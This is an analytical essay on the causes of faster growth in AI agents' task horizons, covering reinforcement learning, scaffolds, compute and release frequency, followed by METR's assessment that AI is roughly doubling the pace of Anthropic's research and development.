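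Estimates of algorithmic progress, the gain from better training methods, have a similar limitation. They are long-run averages, so they can't show whether methods improved faster in 2024. One common estimate is that methods improve about threefold a year and hardware adds another factor of 1.4, which together increase what a fixed budget can achieve about tenfold every 1.6 years. AI assistance might later have helped researchers improve methods faster, but METR dates the many credible claims of this to the year before July 2026, too late to have started the faster trend.

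Data quality could have changed more suddenly. Replacing ordinary web text with experts' worked solutions might give a model a one-time boost, particularly in programming and mathematics. This might explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved so much before the first reasoning models. But developers publish very little about their data, and no yearly measure of its quality exists to compare with METR's trend.

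Later improvements in data may also come from RL. A developer can have a reasoning model attempt many problems, keep the solutions that pass a check and train another model on them. The second model may then give better answers with less computation, because it has learned from reasoning that the first model used computation to produce. In a comparison of the two models, this gain would look like the result of better training data, even though it came from RL and inference compute.

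Steady pretraining progress could also produce a bend in the trend by making RL possible. RL needs some successful attempts to reward. A model that solves a task once in 10,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of at least one success in 100 tries, while a model that solves it once in 50 has about an 87% chance. Gradual improvement in base models could thus have made many more tasks usable for RL at around the same time. That would explain the timing without any jump in pretraining, but nobody has shown that frontier models crossed such a threshold in 2024. If they did, the faster growth depended on both pretraining and RL, and it would make little sense to divide it into separate contributions.

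### Scaffolds

If better agent software caused the faster growth, older models should improve a lot when METR runs them in newer software, and the trend should flatten when every model uses the same software. METR ran five models on the TH1 tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect, which partly tests this explanation.

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon in Inspect (minutes) | Difference in doublings |
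|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −0.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +0.1 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −0.1 |

The average difference between Vivaria and Inspect, ignoring direction, is 0.3 doublings, or a little over 20%. Only the differences for GPT-4o and o3 were significant. METR also compared individual tasks and found higher scores in Vivaria on 51 and in Inspect on 31, but the difference was significant on only three tasks.

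The older software therefore did not handicap the older model. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, the doubling time is 113 days with the Vivaria figures and 102 days with the Inspect figures. Changing the system moves the estimate by about 10%, and both figures are far below 196 days. The difference of half a doubling is also small compared with the uncertainty in a single horizon, which METR has put at about a factor of two in each direction.

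This comparison can't rule out larger effects from a scaffold that suits a particular model. METR developed Triframe, its more elaborate scaffold, for o1-preview, so Triframe appeared at the same time as the first reasoning models. Preliminary tests suggest that GPT-5 does better with Triframe, while Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. METR chooses a scaffold for each model, which raises the measured horizons but increases their growth rate only if newer models benefit more than older ones.

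The large improvements in commercial coding agents in 2025 do not seem to explain the trend either. In its February tests, METR compared its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex, the agents that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their models. When METR resampled the results, Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, practically a tie. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5% of them. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of less than an hour in Codex, although METR used a somewhat different set of tasks for that test.

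METR's explanation is that people normally supervise Claude Code and Codex, whereas agents work alone on METR's tasks. GPT-5 sometimes finished a run in Codex by offering to do more work, though there was no user to respond. These tools may have made models much more useful to programmers without lengthening the models' horizons on METR's tasks.

### Spending and release frequency

Money pays for all the other causes. Rein suggested that exponential growth in spending and computation might produce the exponential trend in horizons, and that the trend could slow if companies can no longer pay for ever larger data centres. This is a reasonable explanation for steady growth in horizons, but it would explain faster growth only if spending also sped up or moved to a more productive use. A shift of money towards RL would fit the timing, but then RL would be the immediate cause.

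More frequent releases can make progress look faster because a record shows up sooner after a developer achieves it. If companies cut the delay between finishing a model and releasing it by three months, the points on METR's chart would move three months earlier. At the long-run rate, that would raise the horizon shown for a given date by about half a doubling. This happens only once, because the delay cannot keep shrinking.

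More frequent releases also make it more likely that a model sets a record because of measurement error. If METR's 95% interval spans a factor of two in each direction, the typical error is about half a doubling. The highest measured horizon among four equally capable models would then be, on average, about a quarter of a doubling above the highest among two. The real difference is probably smaller, because models tested on the same tasks share much of their error.

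Reasoning models set records more often. On TH1, they set nine in the 14 months from o1-preview to Opus 4.5, while non-reasoning models set five in the 19 months from GPT-4 to the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But faster progress also produces more records, so the higher count could be a result of the acceleration rather than a cause. Epoch AI still found acceleration when it adjusted for release frequency. In some tests, it did this by averaging prediction errors over days so that periods with many releases would not count more. Release frequency could explain only a small part of the excess of 3.1 doublings.

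| Cause | Timing | Expected effect on horizons | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning learned through RL | From September 2024 | A jump, then faster growth as developers add RL | Most of the gain on Ord's three benchmarks needs long reasoning; o3 overtakes o1 only at larger budgets | No full comparison at equal budgets on METR's tasks |
| Higher spending per task as a separate choice | From late 2024 | Growth that depends on a rising share of human cost | Ord's hourly costs rise with horizon length | Doubling times stay near three months under cost caps; larger token limits add little |
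| Larger pretraining runs | Steady growth, perhaps a stall by 2024 | No bend, unless models cross a threshold | OpenAI's assurance about effective training compute | GPT-4.5's horizon; no known jump in computation |
| Better data and training methods | Continuous; dates of any jumps unknown | A bend only if gains sped up | Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved before reasoning models | No public measure shows a speed-up in 2024 |
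| Scaffolds | Triframe arrived with o1-preview | A one-time gain, larger for models that suit the software | GPT-4o and o3 scored differently in METR's two systems | Doubling times of 113 and 102 days in the two systems |
| Total spending | Steady growth | Steady growth, with no bend | It pays for computation, data and staff | No known acceleration at the right time |
| More frequent releases | Mainly 2025 | A one-time gain of perhaps half a doubling | Records became more frequent | Epoch AI still finds acceleration after adjusting for release frequency |

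## Whether growth in reinforcement learning can sustain the faster pace

If RL made time horizons grow faster, the faster growth may be temporary. While RL was a small part of training, developers could multiply it many times without adding much to the total cost. Once RL is about as large a part of training as pretraining, they can expand it only as fast as they expand training as a whole, which depends on chips, data centres and money. If this argument is right, growth in 2024 and 2025 was unusually fast and should slow once RL has caught up with pretraining.

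Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, written soon after o3 came out in April 2025, estimated how long that might take. OpenAI seems to have increased its RL computation tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out about four months apart. At that pace RL would grow 1,000-fold a year, while training computation as a whole grows about fourfold, so the gap between them would shrink 250-fold a year. If the largest training runs use G times as much computation as RL does, the number of years until RL catches up is

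t = ln G / ln 250

At the assumed pace, a 1,000-fold gap would close in 15 months, and a 170-fold gap, roughly the distance between DeepSeek-R1's RL and the largest training runs of that period, would close in 11. Epoch AI therefore thought that RL might catch up within a year and then slow to fourfold annual growth. The timing depends heavily on that pace, which comes from a single pair of models. If RL grew tenfold a year, the 170-fold gap would take more than five years to close.

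Slower growth in RL computation could slow the growth of horizons a lot, even if RL kept working as well as before. Between o1 and o3, the horizon on TH1 doubled 1.2 times while RL computation rose tenfold. As a rough estimate, if every tenfold increase brought 1.2 doublings, RL would add 3.6 doublings a year while its computation grew tenfold every four months, but only 0.7 a year once that growth fell to fourfold a year. Both figures are probably too high, because the estimate attributes the whole gain to RL computation even though other things changed between the two models.

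### How much computation developers use for RL

OpenAI's figure comes from a chart in its o3 launch presentation, which plotted scores on the AIME mathematics contest against training computation. OpenAI did not say whether the axis covered all training or only RL. Epoch AI concluded that it almost certainly covered only RL. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% with about 10,000 times less computation than o3, and a model with that little training in total would do very poorly on AIME.

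The chart shows a ratio but no absolute amounts, and most other figures are estimates by outsiders. These estimates are in FLOP, the arithmetic operations that training requires.

| Model | RL computation (FLOP) | Compared with pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 10²⁰ | Under 0.01% | Epoch AI's estimate from Microsoft's report |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | About 10²³ | Under 1% | Epoch AI's estimate from Nvidia's 140,000 chip-hours |
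| DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10²³ | About 20% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| o1 | Not disclosed | Unknown | |
| o3 | 10 times o1's | Unknown | OpenAI's chart, as Epoch AI reads it |
| Grok 4 | Not disclosed | Almost equal | An outside commentator's estimate |
| GPT-5 | Not disclosed | Possibly almost equal | The same commentator's guess |

The figures for Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra are weak evidence about the frontier. Microsoft and Nvidia first trained these models on reasoning written by stronger models, including o3-mini and R1, which means that much of the benefit came from RL that OpenAI and DeepSeek had already done. R1 is a better guide to o1 because the two had similar benchmark scores. However, o1 was probably the larger model, and a larger model takes more compute to train on the same number of tokens.

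Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL. He wrote that raising the amount from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for "huge gains", and that companies were working to reach hundreds of millions and then billions. It is unclear whether the $100,000 and $1 million figures were for real models. If they are about right, developers could increase RL spending roughly a thousandfold before it reached the cost of the largest projects. If Grok 4's RL was almost as large as its pretraining, xAI had already made most of that increase by July 2025.

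Even fewer public figures are available for 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. Epoch AI had put the largest training runs of early 2025 above that level. Anthropic therefore made much more capable models without using more computation per model than the largest projects of a year earlier, which is hard to explain by growth in the amount of pretraining or RL alone. Claude Mythos Preview may be an exception, since one outsider guessed from Anthropic's total supply of chips that it used about 10²⁷ FLOP. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) thought RL's share of training computation was now very high and perhaps impossible to double again, but this is an impression not backed by data.

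### The lead that a temporary speed-up leaves

A period of faster growth leaves horizons permanently longer than the old trend would have made them, even if the old rate then returns. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every 3.5 months grows about 116-fold, while one that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold. The faster path ends up roughly ten times higher. The old trend would take two more years to reach that level, so every later milestone arrives two years earlier.

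An early 2026 forecast on LessWrong made this calculation and described the extra progress as essentially free, because companies' total training costs had not grown any faster than before. Another commentator there had estimated in 2025 that RL would move the trend forward by less than a year. Much of the disagreement comes from which model the excess is counted from. The 1.5 excess doublings on TH1.1 since GPT-4 equal about 10 months of progress at the long-run rate, while the 3.1 since GPT-4o equal about 20.

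### Forecasts and outcomes

In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt was already disappointed with RL's results. Developers had greatly scaled up RL and finished several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but horizons had grown only about 50% faster than their historical rate. He thought the data fitted a one-time bump when o3 came out, followed by growth closer to the old rate. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years. He also lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

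METR's later results support part of this reading. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, seven months later, the horizon doubled every 137 days on TH1 and every 158 days on TH1.1. Both rates are slower than the 80-day doubling from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet on TH1.1, but faster than the 210-day doubling he took as the historical rate.

In early 2026, the LessWrong forecaster expected task horizon growth to start slowing that year and to return fully to one doubling every seven months in 2027. The forecaster thought RL computation probably could not keep growing unusually fast for much more than another year.

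Cotra's forecasts have been both too low and too high. Her January forecast of 24 hours was too low, and in March she guessed that horizons on METR's kind of software task would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them. She guessed this partly because, of 19 METR tasks expected to take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She also thought that very long projects might not be proportionally harder, because people can break a month of work into smaller pieces much more easily than an hour of debugging.

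| Forecast | Expectation | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | 170 days per doubling | About 110 days, with an interval of 64 to 149 |
| LessWrong post, early 2026 | A slowdown beginning in 2026 and complete in 2027 | No visible slowdown |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours |

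METR's estimate of 3.6 months per doubling counts against the forecasts of slower growth, though the slowdown predicted for 2027 may still come. Cotra's March figure of 100 hours by the end of December was too high partly because her starting point, 12 hours in February, was probably an overestimate. Her figures require one doubling every 3.5 months, almost exactly the rate METR later reported. The same growth from 5 hours 20 minutes, the lowest adjusted estimate for Opus 4.6, leads to 44 hours.

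The evidence from 2026 does not refute the catch-up argument. The argument predicts slower growth only after RL stops outpacing the rest of training, and nobody outside the companies knows when that happened, or whether it has. If RL was still growing quickly in 2026, the prediction is untested. Alternatively, RL may have caught up when expected, and something else may have sustained the pace. Epoch AI raised this possibility in 2025, suggesting that better data or methods might have produced most of the gains so far, in which case gains could continue after growth in computation slowed. It also noted the opposite risk, that developers would run out of suitably difficult problems to train on. Finally, a slowdown in the last few months would be hard to see in a line fitted to releases over a long period, because such a line changes slowly.

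Horizons could also keep growing quickly without further growth in RL if models now do a good part of the work of improving models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on this comes from one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research and development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

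*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying it saw measurements from pretraining and RL, the training computation used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up the company, and forecasts for a future model. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR saw far more than outsiders normally do, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

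Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can check only a small part of the case. Anthropic described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where they depended on removed information. It adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite unsure how to combine it.

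METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

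The result depends on which models METR includes. Bot Mutiny reports speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times across different analyses, and 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview rather than a lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. dprkay tried several versions of METR's graph and thought the data fitted well with a jump at Mythos followed by growth about 1.6 times as fast as before. A larger pretraining run could explain the jump, but faster growth afterwards needs a cause that keeps operating.

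Data from after the assessment suggest that the pace has held. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) noted in December that Anthropic had mentioned an internal model with an AECI of 186.3, while its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 179.4. Commenters on the post judged that this fit the faster trend of around two points a month.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain. It thought factors other than AI had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

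If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put this five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, which most of them had helped to write, and brought their forecasts for fully automated AI research forward to 2027.

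AI would have to help researchers a great deal to have this effect. Cotra (2026), who did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence, calculated how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more training computation and from better methods. If each contributed half of the old pace and computation kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Improving methods takes both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement with the same computation for experiments would take nine times (3²) the labour.

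Cotra allowed for a speed-up of four to nine times at the start of the acceleration. She thought about ten times might be necessary by now, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. The two figures are strikingly close, but hers depends heavily on its assumptions, and people are not very good at estimating how much a tool speeds them up.

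The amount of code produced is a more objective measure, but a poor one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026) found that if the new code were as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone would more than double a researcher's total output in every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagreed. A doubling would also be well short of the fourfold to tenfold gain that Cotra's argument needs.

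Grendel1209 (2026) argued in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that if AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, a similar speedup should be visible at OpenAI, whose models were not far behind. OpenAI's published figures show that its researchers' token use had risen about 900% since July and code per person had risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This is a fair objection to using tokens or code to measure research, but it doesn't show that progress was flat, because the supply of chips limits how many experiments anyone can run, and AI might help researchers choose better ones.

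Earlier forecasts also make METR's conclusion surprising. The LessWrong post from early 2026 guessed that AI would double the pace of research inside the companies when horizons reached about six months, and ryan_greenblatt expected a substantial effect at about one month. METR reported the doubling when measured horizons were around a work week. Either models are much more useful to AI researchers than their horizons suggest, or AI contributed less to the doubling than METR concluded. The people METR interviewed also disagreed somewhat about the cause. dprkay quotes one Anthropic researcher who favored a factor other than AI, which Anthropic removed from the report. Two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor.

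Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when it said in a public document that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version stated this less confidently, and that METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of Anthropic's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low.

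### A new acceleration or a late one

The speed-up at Anthropic began around October 2025, a year after o1-preview, and is separate from the 2024 speed-up in task horizons. METR measured it against a baseline that starts in March 2024 and already includes most of the faster growth of the first reasoning models. Coding agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused the earlier speed-up. If METR is right, RL or something else raised the pace in 2024, and AI-assisted research has raised it again since.

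nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still active in November 2026, proposed a simpler history. The bend of 2024 in the Epoch Capabilities Index was really a bend in OpenAI's models, which then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but they show one of about the same size, a doubling of the slope, in late 2025. The frontier did not speed up twice and reach four times its original rate. Each company sped up once, at different times, so Anthropic's acceleration could be the effect of large-scale RL arriving there a year later.

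This fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 times for all developers together, since OpenAI's earlier speed-up would already be in the baseline. METR's time horizons also show little sign of a second acceleration. In 2025 the frontier horizon on TH1.1 doubled about every four months. If that pace had doubled after Opus 4.5, the horizon would have doubled about six times in a year, to roughly 340 hours, many times the work-week horizon METR reported in November. The comparison is loose because the task suites differ and Anthropic's best models were unreleased, but the gap is large.

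Other evidence fits the theory less well. On METR's tasks, Anthropic's horizons already doubled about every 107 days in 2024, nearly as fast as OpenAI's. Anthropic also released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before its acceleration began. The theory therefore holds only if Anthropic used RL on a modest scale at first and expanded it greatly only towards the end of 2025. METR's finding about training computation is compatible with that, since RL can grow a lot without an unusual rise in total computation. METR saw Anthropic's RL data and still gave most of the current credit to AI, but it also suspected other causes in late 2025, when nostalgebraist's explanation would have mattered most.

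Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any RL, could help separate these explanations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December, a month after OpenAI's chief scientist published OpenAI's. If loss fell steadily while capabilities sped up, the change probably came from RL or another later stage of training. That still wouldn't show whether people or AI assistants improved the later stage, because both can write RL environments and debug training code.

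Davidson thinks RL made progress easier, so that the same research effort achieved more. He thinks this explains some of the recent speed-up, but only a little if METR is right that AI labour explains most of it. The less AI labour contributed, the more of the speed-up must have come from progress getting easier. Which cause was larger matters considerably for the future pace, because gains from a new method shrink as developers exhaust it, whereas AI labour grows as the models improve, at least until researchers run short of computing power for experiments.
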